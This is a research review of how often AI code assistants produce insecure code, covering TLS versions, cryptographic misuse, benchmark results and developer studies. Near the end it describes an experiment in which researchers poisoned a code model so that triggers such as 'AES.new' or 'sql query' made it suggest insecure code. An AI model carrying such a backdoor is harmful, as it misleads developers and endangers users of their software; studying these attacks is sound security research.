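All 76 socket programs (100%) failed because they left out the extra lines that make a plain Java socket verify the hostname. An attacker with a valid certificate for another domain could therefore pose as the intended server, even over TLS 1.3. None of the 20 types of misuse that Mousavi and colleagues identified across all the libraries concerns the protocol version, so the 100% figure does not measure the use of outdated TLS. Some of the 76 programs may have requested TLS 1.0 and others may have left the version to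 Java, but the published counts do not separate them.

GPT-4 wrote 66 valid programs for the certificate validation tasks, but the researchers counted only the 27 that used `TrustManager`, the interface through which a program supplies its own validation. All 27 validated certificates incorrectly, most of them because the validation method was empty and so accepted every certificate. This result covers only programs in which GPT-4 wrote its own validation. Java validates certificates by default, so some of the 39 excluded programs may have relied on the built-in check and been safe. A developer who asks for "a program for certificate validation" may be worse off than one who only asks for a connection to a server, because the request encourages the model to replace a check that already works.

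For encryption functions outside TLS, 62% of GPT-4's programs contained misuse. Mousavi and colleagues compare this with an earlier survey of more than 2,000 Java projects on GitHub, where 64% of the uses of the same library contained misuse. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the survey counted individual uses inside larger projects, which averaged 3.9 uses each, while the GPT-4 figure counts whole programs, each written for one small task. The comparison makes it plausible that GPT-4 did about as badly as the people whose code it learned from, but those people weren't doing the same tasks.

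### Old options in encryption code

The encryption tasks come closer to the question of outdated options, although they do not involve TLS. Several of the faults that Mousavi and colleagues found are settings that a program selects with a single name or number:

| Task | Weak option | Programs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt with a shared key | ECB mode | 86 of 89 (97%) |
| Sign data | RSA key too short | 45 of 83 (54%) |
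| Encrypt with a public key | RSA key too short | 20 of 85 (24%) |
| Compute a hash | MD5 or SHA-1 | 13 of 86 (15%) |

Like TLS 1.0, short RSA keys and the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 were once normal. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 kept using them because they survive in unmaintained code. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* gives the same explanation for why Copilot suggested MD5 for storing passwords. In that study's three password scenarios, 40 of 61 completions failed to protect the passwords properly.

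ECB mode was never a good choice for ordinary messages because it encrypts identical blocks of data to identical output, which leaves patterns in the data visible. It is common because Java uses it by default when a program asks for AES encryption without naming a mode. This default is still unsafe, unlike the default for TLS versions in current Python. A model that tends to write the shortest common version of a call will therefore produce a secure setting with one library and an insecure setting with the other.

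In the same month, the same model chose the weak option in 15% of programs for one task and 97% for another. An average over the four tasks would therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another setting, such as the TLS version.

Mousavi and colleagues also found programs that used deprecated libraries, but they excluded these from the misuse rate because they classed them as choosing the wrong library. For fingerprint login on Android, only 9 of 31 valid programs used the current interface. Most of the others used one that Google had deprecated in 2018, three years before GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 could have learned the replacement but usually wrote the old interface, as one would expect if the amount of older text in the training data determines which interface it writes. For checking whether an Android device has been tampered with, most programs used an interface deprecated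 in 2023, after the training cutoff. That case has a simpler explanation, since the training data could not have included the change.

For a newer study, *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder write 240 encryption programs in Rust. They found no deprecated interfaces, but the models had little opportunity to choose one because every prompt named a modern cipher and the library version to use. Only 56 programs (23.3%) compiled, and 32 of these (57%) contained a weakness.

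The 57% describes a milder problem than the earlier results, though the figures are similar. All 32 programs used `unwrap()`, a Rust shortcut that stops the program when an operation fails. An attacker who can send a malformed message might crash the program, but could not read anyone's data that way. Only two programs had a critical flaw. One contained its encryption key in the source code, and the other encrypted two messages with the same nonce, a number that must never repeat under one key. None of the 56 programs used a deprecated interface, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, even if we treat the programs as independent.

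The 240 programs were probably far from independent, so they provide much less information than 240 separate attempts would. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, at which a model gives nearly the same answer each time, and collected ten answers per combination of model, cipher and prompt. In one combination all ten compiled, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder failed on every program for one of the two ciphers.

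Part of the explanation for the failed programs is also doubtful. Elsayed and colleagues attribute 41% of the failures to calls to functions that don't exist, such as `generate_nonce()`. But they told the models to use that function in one of their prompts, and a program that calls it compiled successfully. Some of the failed programs may instead have lacked an import. In any case, an agent in 2026 would see the compiler's error and try again, so the 23.3% is a poor guide to the code that developers end up with. The three researchers work at Texas A&M University–San Antonio and wrote the analyzer that found the weaknesses.

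### Choosing a cryptographic algorithm

Veracode, which has run the longest series of tests on current models, also sells code scanners and a tool that repairs the flaws they find. In a November 2025 announcement of its results, it recommended both continuous scanning and its own repair product. Veracode has a commercial interest in high failure rates, and it uses its own scanner to determine which programs fail. The series is still useful for comparing models and kinds of weakness because the tasks and method have stayed the same.

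Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses. In each task, a model completes a function based on a comment describing what the function should do. Both safe and unsafe code can satisfy the description, and the prompt doesn't mention security. The model passes if a scanner doesn't find the weakness that the task tests for.

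| Share of tasks passed | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic algorithm | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Overall average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

The fourth weakness is log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's log. Models passed 12% of those tasks in July. The four July figures average 49%, so the overall figure of 56% must be weighted differently or perhaps cover a different set of models.

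The October round included 18 models, and Veracode (2026) called the rise to 62% the first meaningful gain since the series began. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place with 73%. The announcement lists the previous record as 68%, which GPT-5.5 scored in July, but the spring update reports 70–72% for GPT-5 models with extended reasoning. Compared with those earlier scores, the best result has risen by only one to three points in about a year.

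Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that nearly all of the October gain came from one kind of flaw. That flaw must have been log injection, because results for the other three kinds hardly changed. The gain therefore has no bearing on old cryptographic options, where the pass rate rose by less than half a point.

The cryptography result is the best available stand-in for a result on TLS versions. It falls under CWE-327, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, as do CodeQL's warnings about old TLS versions. In both cases the model chooses among a few names at one point in the code, and the program works with any of them. Cross-site scripting is harder to avoid because the model has to trace a user's input through the program to where it appears on a web page. Veracode gives this as the likely reason for the gap between 87% and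 15%.

If models produce unsafe TLS versions about as often as they produce weak algorithms, roughly one in eight of the TLS versions they write is unsafe. This is a guess by analogy, and the actual rate may well differ, because an unsafe TLS setting can be a pinned version, a minimum that is too low, or a missing line on an old platform, whereas a weak algorithm usually appears by name. Five tasks per language is also a very small sample. Scanners can't always distinguish MD5 used to protect a password from MD5 used only to detect a damaged file, so some of the 13% may be harmless.

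The programming language probably also matters. In the spring round, models passed 62% of the Python tasks but only 29% of the Java tasks, and they did badly in Java even on weaknesses they usually avoid in other languages. Veracode suspects that the models learned too much from Java code written before modern security frameworks. This agrees with the explanation that Mousavi and colleagues give for short keys and old hashes, but neither group could inspect the training data. Veracode reported that Java results had improved by the summer but were still the worst of the four languages.

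The series gives little reason to expect a larger or more specialized model to solve the problem. In July, large models averaged 53%, compared with 51% for medium and small ones, and models built for coding did no better than general ones. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the rest.

### AI-generated code in published software

Laboratory tests measure what a model writes for tasks that researchers picked. Published software is better evidence of the real-world risk because it contains the code that developers asked for and kept. However, it is hard to tell which parts a model wrote, since generated code carries no reliable mark.

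Fu, Liang and colleagues searched GitHub for code that developers had labelled as Copilot's, typically in a comment. The first version of their study, *Security Weaknesses of Copilot Generated Code in GitHub* (2023), found 42 kinds of security weakness, with 36% of the snippets affected, according to Mousavi and colleagues. A later version, with 733 snippets, found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript snippets.

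Schreiber and Tippe (2025) used the same kind of label on a larger scale in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. They collected 7,703 files that developers had attributed to an AI tool, ChatGPT in more than 90% of cases, and scanned them with CodeQL. It found weaknesses that it could assign to a CWE category in about 12% of the files, far below the rates from laboratory tests. Many files do nothing that could be insecure, and CodeQL misses some weaknesses that a person would find.

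Researchers at Georgia Tech work backwards from CVEs, the entries in a public register of specific vulnerabilities. They find the change that introduced each flaw and look for signs that an AI tool made it. Some agents leave such signs automatically, for example by listing themselves as co-author of every change they record. This method finds flaws that reached users and that somebody thought serious enough to register. It cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how much AI-written code produced no CVE. A rising count could mean that models write worse code, that people use them more, or that more tools leave such signs.

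All three methods miss most generated code. Developers rarely add a comment when they accept a one-line completion, and a TLS constant usually takes only one line. Veracode estimates that AI tools write roughly half of the committed code in organizations that have adopted them, so a few thousand labelled files are a tiny sample. The sample is also not random, and the direction of its bias is hard to guess, because people who label AI code may be more careful than others or may be beginners trying out a tool. An unsafe setting in a labelled file may also be human-written, if a developer added it later or the model wrote only the documentation.

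CVE counts are especially likely to miss old TLS settings. A low minimum version seldom does visible harm, so people are less likely to notice and register it than a flaw that lets a stranger read a database.

### Why the percentages differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their choice of tasks. Veracode's July average pass rate of 56% combines two weaknesses that models usually avoid, SQL injection and insecure cryptography, with two that they rarely avoid, cross-site scripting and log injection. The same models, checked by the same scanner, would have passed about 85% of a test limited to the first pair and about 14% of one limited to the second.

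The definition of "insecure" can matter just as much. The Rust study allows a direct comparison, because the researchers ran two tools on the same programs:

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Genuine problems found by CodeQL, among programs that compiled | 0 of 56 (0%) |
| Critical flaws found by the researchers' own analyzer | 2 of 56 (3.6%) |
| Flaws of any severity found by that analyzer | 32 of 56 (57%) |
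| Programs that compiled and had no flaw, among all those written | 24 of 240 (10%) |

CodeQL raised two alarms, both false and both in the same program. Someone could accurately report from this experiment either that none of the working code had a confirmed problem or that 90% of the answers were unusable or flawed.

The last row also shows how much a study's results depend on whether it counts broken programs. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* and Veracode judge security without checking whether the program works. A July 2026 test of four models checked both. Between 83% and 95% of the programs worked, depending on the model, but only 24–36% were both working and secure. A developer would soon notice and discard a program that doesn't work, so the danger comes from the large group of programs that work but are insecure.

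Then there is the unit. The survey of Java projects that Mousavi and colleagues use for comparison found misuse in 64% of library uses and in 72% of projects. They also cite a study of 10,000 Android apps in which nearly 95% of the apps contained at least one cryptographic misuse. Larger units give higher numbers because they contain more chances to go wrong. Suppose a model picks a weak algorithm in 13% of cases and a program needs ten such choices. If the choices were independent, the chance of at least one weak algorithm in the program would be

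```text
1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 75%
```

A model that has written a safe call once tends to repeat it, so real choices are not independent and the true share of affected programs would be lower. But a model can choose an insecure option 13% of the time and still include at least one in most of its programs.

### What a count of TLS versions would need

Measuring how often models suggest outdated TLS versions would require a test built for that purpose. Some material for such a test already exists, because Mousavi and colleagues published all of GPT-4's answers. Anyone could search the 205 valid JSSE programs for version names. The result would describe a model from 2023, but it would show how many programs named a version at all. Many may not have, because Java's usual way of opening a TLS socket leaves the version to the platform.

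A useful test of current models would record separately whether the code pins a version, sets a minimum version or leaves the version unset. Some tasks would start from an empty file and others from old code. The test would also include tasks that require server configuration files, which none of the laboratory tests above include. The survey of nginx setups on GitHub doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't identify which files a model wrote.

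The test would have to be fairly large. If a model writes an old version in 1% of its answers, researchers need about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they need that many for each language and each kind of starting file. The Rust study collected ten answers per condition, and Mousavi and colleagues collected thirty.

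## Is code written with an assistant less secure than code written without one?

The most direct comparison of TLS versions in code written with and without an assistant found almost no difference. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers a TLS task and let half of them use Copilot. The TLS version was outdated or missing in 18 of the 22 programs written with Copilot and in 19 of the 22 written without it. Studies of other security tasks have had conflicting results, and all of them are small.

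### The human baseline

Measuring whether an assistant makes code less secure requires a comparison group that does the same task without it. The model's failure rate alone isn't enough, because developers without an assistant would still write the code themselves or copy it, quite possibly from the same old examples the model learned from. If they leave out hostname verification as often as GPT-4 does, removing the model wouldn't make that mistake less common.

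People made these mistakes long before assistants existed. In 2012, researchers found that payment software, mobile banking apps and other programs bypassed certificate validation, as Mousavi and colleagues recount. Forums were one source of bad code. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, cite a 2016 study by Acar and colleagues in which developers who relied on Stack Overflow wrote less secure code. In 2017, Fischer and colleagues found code copied from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of Android apps, and 97.9% of those apps had vulnerabilities, according to Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*

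Copying code doesn't always make a program less secure. In a 2018 experiment on password storage that Yardim and colleagues also describe, everyone who pasted in code submitted a secure solution. An assistant is another source of code to copy, so its effect depends on whether its code is more or less secure than what the developer would otherwise have found.

In an earlier study, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan built prompts from code in which people had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the same vulnerability in about 33% of cases, according to Mousavi and colleagues. Comparing that rate with the human rate is unfair, because the researchers picked only cases where a person had failed, which made the human failure rate 100%. A fair test gives everyone the same new task and decides at random who gets the assistant.

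### A TLS socket with and without Copilot

Mousavi and colleagues recruited freelancers with at least a year of Java experience and told them that both correctness and security would count. Each developer had two hours for two tasks, one with Copilot and one without. For each task, 22 people had Copilot and 22 did not, and everyone could search the web.

In the TLS task, the developers completed the Java method `createSSLSocket`, which had to return a socket for a secure connection to a server. In the other task, they used OAuth to write the login step of a desktop program that counts unread Gmail messages. OAuth lets a program access a user's data without receiving the user's password. Two reviewers then checked every program that worked, or nearly worked, for known kinds of API misuse.

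| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| **TLS task** | | |
| Working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Outdated or unspecified TLS version | 19 | 18 |
| Accepts any certificate | 2 | 1 |
| No hostname verification | 22 | 22 |
| Developer recognized the code as insecure | 3 | 1 |
| **OAuth task** | | |
| Working programs | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
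| Average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Developer recognized the code as insecure | 5 | 2 |

Copilot made the developers faster at both tasks and doubled the number who finished the harder one, but it had little effect on security. None of the programs was fully secure, and none of the 44 TLS programs verified the hostname, including those that professionals wrote without a model. The same researchers had earlier found this fault in all 76 of GPT-4's TLS socket programs.

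Almost everyone got certificate validation right, probably because it took no effort. The researchers had added the server's certificate to Java's list of trusted certificates on every machine, so the built-in check worked immediately. More developers might have turned the check off if the certificate had been untrusted, as it is on many test servers. The library's design mattered more than the assistant in this experiment. Both groups were mostly safe where Java handled security by default, but failed where they had to add code for it.

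None of the OAuth programs in either group used the `state` parameter, which ties Google's response to the session that requested it, or PKCE, which proves that the program finishing a login is the one that started it. Some of the reviewers' other criticisms seem harsh. They objected when a program kept its OAuth secret in its code or in an unencrypted local file, but a desktop program has to carry that secret somewhere, and anyone with a copy of the program can look for it.

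After each task, the developers rated the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". They disagreed in only 11 of 88 cases, three of them after using Copilot. The difference between the groups with and without Copilot was not statistically significant. The 11 cases don't include neutral answers, so developers may have had doubts in other cases too.

Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked for a security review of working OAuth code, received advice on storing credentials, and stopped without following it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the code in its first answer still accepted every certificate. When the developer asked it to double-check, Copilot restored Java's normal certificate validation.

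The researchers later reopened 38 developers' saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". It corrected 13 of 14 version misuses, the one program that accepted any certificate, and 42% of the missing hostname checks. Copilot could usually supply a better TLS setting, but had not done so when the developers asked only for a working connection.

### What the version count leaves open

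The 19 and 18 cases include both programs that named an outdated version and programs that named none, which are very different faults. Current Java installations disable TLS 1.0 and 1.1, so a program that names no version is exposed only on an old installation. On an up-to-date machine, the number of programs that would connect over TLS 1.0 could be close to zero in both groups.

The combined count could also hide a difference between the groups. In the examples that Mousavi and colleagues print, the unaided developer asked for "SSL", while the developer with Copilot left the version out. If this were typical, Copilot would have replaced old names with an unset version, which is usually an improvement. Two examples can't establish that, and the two choices may not differ in practice, because Java usually treats `"SSL"` as another name for `"TLS"`. Counting old names and missing names separately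 would be more informative.

The same problem affects the 13 corrections. If Copilot "corrected" an unset version by writing TLS 1.2 into the code, the setting will go out of date instead of improving with each Java update.

The sample was also too small to rule out a large difference in either direction. Outdated or missing versions appeared in 86% of the unaided programs and 82% of the assisted ones. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points lower with Copilot to 17 points higher. Researchers would need about 240 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 86% to 76%.

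The experiment couldn't have shown any harm from Copilot on hostname verification, because the unaided developers already failed at it every time. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot added no security risk in their setting, noting that every program in both groups contained some misuse. But that overall rate couldn't have been higher with Copilot, because it was already 100% without it. The version result is better evidence for their conclusion, since at least three unaided developers got the version right.

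In the experiment, Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models are much stronger, and developers increasingly give whole tasks to agents. The experiment is therefore a good comparison of two ways of working with a 2024 assistant, but weak evidence of how often a current model writes an old TLS version.

### Cryptographic tasks with an early assistant

Perry and colleagues carried out the study that people cite most often for the view that assistants make code less secure. They recruited 47 people, mostly students. Of these, 33 could use an assistant built on Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, and 14 worked without it. The researchers analyzed five short tasks, none of them about TLS. Their published categories give the following shares of secure answers:

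| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a database entry (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number as text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The signing task is the closest to the problem of outdated TLS defaults. The assistant tended to choose a library with an unsafe source of random numbers, and such libraries often carried a warning in their documentation. One participant received code that failed because an import was missing, added the import, wrote some tests, saw them pass and submitted the answer. The tests checked whether the signature worked, so they would have passed even if it was unsafe.

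In the encryption task, people with the assistant more often used trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another. Such ciphers are far worse than an outdated setting, but current models are unlikely to use them when someone asks for encryption.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the phrase "significantly less secure" in the paper's summary suggests. Across all tasks, and after allowing for experience and security training, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. None of the five separate estimates from the same model remained significant after correction for multiple tests, although there were significant differences for encryption and signing in simpler comparisons.

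For the database task, the share of unaided people whose code allowed SQL injection is 7% in the paper's text but 21% in a table. That group had 14 people, so the figures correspond to one person and three people. The reported p-value of 0.041 matches one person. With three, the difference between the aided and unaided groups would not be significant.

Still, the assistant's users did worse on four of the five tasks, and on every task they rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect on confidence, possibly because nearly everyone in their study was already too confident.

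### Memory errors in C

Two studies of programming in C found little or no harm from using an assistant. C programmers manage memory by hand, and small mistakes can let an attacker crash or take over a program. These studies don't directly measure the security of TLS settings, but they test whether the loss of security that Perry and colleagues observed applies more generally.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked 58 students to write a shopping list program over two weeks. Half received suggestions from another version of Codex. The researchers tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe bugs per line was at most 10% higher than the other group's, a tolerance borrowed from medical trials. The data supported this for code that compiled (p = 0.04). For code that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), although the assisted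 group's average rate of severe bugs was up to 22% lower.

The 10% is therefore an upper limit that the researchers chose in advance, and the assisted group had fewer bugs per line. But it had 2.21 severe bugs per compiling function, slightly above the unassisted group's 2.09. The assisted students wrote longer programs, averaging 281 lines compared with 248, which lowers their rate of bugs per line.

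Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 people, nearly all students, solve two C problems, one with Copilot and one without. They told everyone to write secure code. Each program started with a score of 100 and lost points for each vulnerability it had from the researchers' list. On the easier problem, writing a sign-in function, the median score was 82 with or without Copilot. On the harder one, processing a file of transactions, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without.

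The gain on the harder problem may well be due to chance (p = 0.36). Each vulnerability lowered a program's score on that problem by about eight points, so the average scores, 56.7 and 50.0, differed by less than one vulnerability per program. Asare and colleagues suggest that people facing a hard problem concentrate on getting anything to work, while Copilot's code stays about as secure as it is on easier problems. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

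### What developers were asked to do

Yardim and colleagues tested instructions and assistants together. In early 2024 they hired 80 freelancers to write a website's registration feature in Java, including password storage. A safe program hashes each password with a random value, called a salt, using a slow function such as bcrypt before storing it, so that someone who steals the database can't easily recover the passwords.

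The researchers divided the freelancers at random into four groups of 20, each with a different instruction, and scored their programs from 0 to 7. A score of 6 met the industry standard.

| Instruction | Used an assistant | Average first score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 20 | 1.3 |
| Use an AI tool | 15 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Store the password securely | 11 of 20 | 4.0 |
| Both | 13 of 20 | 3.3 |

Asking for secure storage made a large and statistically significant difference. Without that request, 32 of 40 freelancers first stored the passwords as plain text. Many knew how to do better, and when the researchers asked for a more secure version, the average in this group rose from 1.3 to 5.2.

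Asking people to use an AI tool lowered the average by 1.0 point without the security request and by 0.7 with it, but neither difference was significant. This is the study's only randomized evidence about assistants, and it is diluted because 18 of the 40 people not asked to use AI used an assistant anyway, while 12 of the 40 who were asked did not.

Yardim and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion by comparing people who chose to use an assistant with people who chose not to. In the group asked both to use an AI tool and to write secure code, the 13 who used one averaged 4.6 points and the seven who didn't averaged 0.9, a significant difference. But careless reading of the task could explain both why those seven didn't use a tool and why six of them first stored passwords as plain text. The assistant may also have helped, because a developer who pastes a whole task description into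 a chat passes on the security request without having to think about it.

The comparison with the years before assistants has a similar weakness. In an earlier version of the experiment, first scores averaged 0.4 without a security request and 1.8 with one. The new averages are higher, at 1.3 and 4.0, and Yardim and colleagues credit AI assistance. But the people who used no assistant also scored higher than before, averaging 1.4 and 3.7. The researchers had also recruited from a different platform, so much of the improvement probably has another cause.

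### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Assistant | Security with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 freelancers | Copilot with GPT-4o | About the same |
| Perry and colleagues | 47 people, mostly students | Codex | Worse on four of five tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex, another version | About the same |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 people, mostly students | Copilot | Same on the easier task, perhaps better on the harder |
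| Yardim and colleagues | 80 freelancers | Any, mostly ChatGPT | No clear effect of asking people to use AI |

The kind of task probably explains the most. The best clue comes from the study by Perry and colleagues, where the same people used the same assistant on every task. They did worse than people working alone on the Python and JavaScript tasks, but not on the C task. People working alone also made many mistakes in C, so the assistant had less room to make the code worse. Encryption and signing often depend on the choice of a library or cipher, and an early model's bad choice could replace a good one that the developer would have found in the documentation.

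Mousavi and colleagues found no harm from using an assistant, though one would expect some because TLS settings resemble the encryption tasks in this respect. One reason may be that their unaided developers chose just as badly, leaving little room for Copilot to do worse. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o is a much better model than Codex.

Asare and colleagues consider the difference between tools the main reason for the conflicting results. But the quality of the early tools doesn't predict the outcome, since Perry and colleagues used a more powerful version of Codex than Sandoval and colleagues did and found more harm. Participants also used the tools differently. Those in the Perry study typed requests into a separate window and copied the answers, while the C programmers in the Sandoval study saw suggestions in the editor as they typed.

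Instructions explain why overall security varies so much, but not why the effect of an assistant varies. In most of these studies, both groups received the same instructions. When Yardim and colleagues varied the instructions, asking people to use AI lowered scores by about the same amount whether or not they were also told about security. In the TLS task, everyone knew that security would count, yet most left the version outdated or unset. A general reminder apparently isn't enough when the developer doesn't know about the missing step.

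The studies may also disagree less than the summaries suggest. Perry and colleagues estimated that the assistant halved the odds of a secure answer. The TLS version result is compatible with a halving, no effect or a considerable improvement. With so few people in each group, studies of the same true effect would often find opposite results.

### Amplifying old defaults or carrying them on

An assistant amplifies an insecure default if it makes the default more common than in code written without the assistant, and merely perpetuates it if the default appears about as often. For TLS versions, rates of 82% with Copilot and 86% without would suggest that the assistant perpetuates the insecure default rather than amplifying it.

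Even if an assistant doesn't raise the failure rate, it can increase the number of insecure programs. In the OAuth task, 20 people with Copilot finished a working program, compared with 10 without it, and all of these programs had security faults. Since broken programs don't reach users, Copilot doubled the number of insecure programs that could. Copilot also sped up the TLS task. At the average times, a developer could write about 2.3 programs an hour alone and 4.3 with Copilot. At the measured misuse rates, about 2.0 and 3.5 of these would have an outdated or missing TLS version. Developers spend only part of their time writing TLS sockets, so the real increase would be smaller.

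An assistant can also repeat a mistake within one program. Sandoval and colleagues traced a memory error in which a program keeps using text after the memory holding it may have been released. Among the 24 assisted students whose programs contained this error, it first appeared in a suggestion for 17 and in the student's own file for seven. For five of those seven, the model then suggested it too. One student saw the error in 20 suggestions, accepted ten, and still had five copies in the finished program.

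Across all bugs, however, suggestions were no worse than the students' own code. About 36% of the bugs and 34% of the lines came from suggestions. The assistant may have spread the common memory error, which students might have made less often alone. For most other bugs, it seems to have contributed in proportion to how much code it wrote. An old TLS constant could spread through a file as the memory error may have, but nobody has traced that happening.

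Users sometimes turn down the modern option an assistant offers. Before the experiment with freelancers, Yardim and colleagues observed 21 students doing a similar task. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to two of them, but they didn't want to use an extra library or couldn't get it to load, so they asked for a version in plain Java. ChatGPT gave them SHA-256, a hash function too fast to protect passwords well. One of the two programs also lacked a salt, although ChatGPT's first answer had included one.

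Of the 46 freelancers who used an assistant, 30 (65%) had bcrypt in their final programs, compared with 13 of the 34 who didn't use one (38%). Six of those 34 only encoded the passwords in Base64, which anyone can reverse, as did two of the 46. The freelancers chose whether to use an assistant, so the figures don't show that it caused the difference, but they are consistent with assistants replacing bad habits as well as good ones. If developers would usually copy an old forum answer instead, even a mediocre model may be an improvement. Experiments with deliberately insecure suggestions can't show whether assistants make code more or less secure overall, because they measure what developers accept, not how often an ordinary assistant leads them to a less secure choice.

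None of the five studies also tested work on old programs, where a model is most likely to write an outdated option. Participants began with a blank file or a prepared skeleton. In a ten-year-old program, an assistant may repeat an outdated constant from a few lines above, but a developer working alone might copy it too.

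## Why do developers accept insecure suggestions?

Developers accept insecure suggestions mostly because the code works and nothing prompts them to look at it again. In the experiments below, participants usually checked only that the program did its job. Few chose an unsafe option after comparing it with a safe one. Most of this evidence comes from studies of encryption, password storage and code review. For TLS versions, the Copilot experiment by Mousavi and colleagues recorded what developers submitted but did not test why.

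| Possible reason | Basis for applying it to TLS versions |
|---|---|
| The unsafe name looks like the safe one | An argument about TLS options, not tested on developers |
| The code works | Observed in the Copilot experiment |
| The developer doesn't know the library | A weak trend in the Copilot experiment; otherwise carried over from encryption |
| A ready answer ends the search | Carried over from encryption |
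| Reviewers aren't looking for security flaws | Carried over from an outdated hash function and SQL injection |

### Names that look alike

Schuster and colleagues designed their attacks on code completers to produce unsafe suggestions that a programmer would find plausible. They argued that `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` qualifies because it looks familiar, harmless and very similar to `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, the confusingly named option that negotiates the best shared version. `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` is also still common in old code. But they tested only models, so their work doesn't show how often a person would confuse the two names.

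Some developers probably accept `PROTOCOL_TLSv1` because they read it as a name for the whole TLS family, since all four TLS versions begin with 1. Knowing that SSL is obsolete may even make this mistake more likely. A developer who knows this might replace `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, which negotiates the version, with `PROTOCOL_TLSv1`, which allows only TLS 1.0.

### Code that works

All 44 programs in the TLS task connected to the server, including the 37 that specified an outdated TLS version or no version, so anyone who ran one saw the expected result. Functional tests usually miss the problem too, because they normally check that a connection succeeds. To catch a minimum version that is too low, a test must have the program connect to a TLS 1.0 server and check that the connection fails. Developers are unlikely to write that test unless they are already thinking about the TLS version.

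The developers also said little about security in their requests. Two deliberately raised it with Copilot, and five others used security-related words copied from the task description, such as "securely connect to the server". The answers to these five requests still contained one or two of the three TLS faults that Mousavi and colleagues looked for.

One of Copilot's answers included code that accepted every certificate, along with advice to replace that part before production use. That advice stays in the chat window if someone copies only the code.

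Developers' reasons for trusting these tools have little to do with security. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) surveyed 238 people, about 90% of them students, although most had done some paid programming. When they explained why they trusted or distrusted suggested code, they mainly discussed whether it worked and did what they needed. Only three mentioned security as a reason for distrust.

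### An experiment with planted suggestions

Oh and colleagues followed the survey with a lab experiment on 30 professional developers from three companies, who averaged ten years of programming experience. Ten had a code generator, which turns a written request into a block of code. Another ten had an inline completion tool, and the rest had no AI tool.

Both tools used CodeGen, an open model with about six billion parameters. The researchers had trained it to suggest insecure code whenever a request contained a trigger such as `AES.new` or "sql query". They did not tell the developers about this training or the purpose of the experiment.

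Each developer had three Python tasks: encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and run a system command to find a domain's IP address. The next table shows how many developers had each unsafe choice in their final code, with the number who took it from the tool in parentheses.

| Unsafe choice | Code generator | Inline completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
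| Encryption key written into the code | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Query open to SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Command open to injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

One person without a tool didn't complete the encryption task. Because the researchers planted the suggestions, the figures measure how readily people keep unsafe code that a tool offers, but not how often an ordinary tool offers it.

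The encryption mode, which a program also selects by name, is the closest parallel to a TLS version. The difference between eight of ten people with the generator and one of nine without a tool is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005, Fisher's exact test). The difference between inline completion and no tool could easily be due to chance.

For SQL injection, the planted code made no difference to the total, because nine of the ten people without a tool made the same mistake. But for the system command, eight of them wrote safe code without thinking about it, because they left out the `shell` option, which Python turns off by default. The tool's suggestion turned it on. An assistant does the same kind of damage when it writes an old TLS version into a call that would otherwise use a good library default.

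### How a ready answer ends the search

The people without a tool chose a safe encryption mode because they copied code from a better source than the generator's users did, not because they knew more about encryption. Most searched the web, and four of them used the same page, whose example had a safe mode called EAX. Others followed the library's official documentation, which also recommended EAX.

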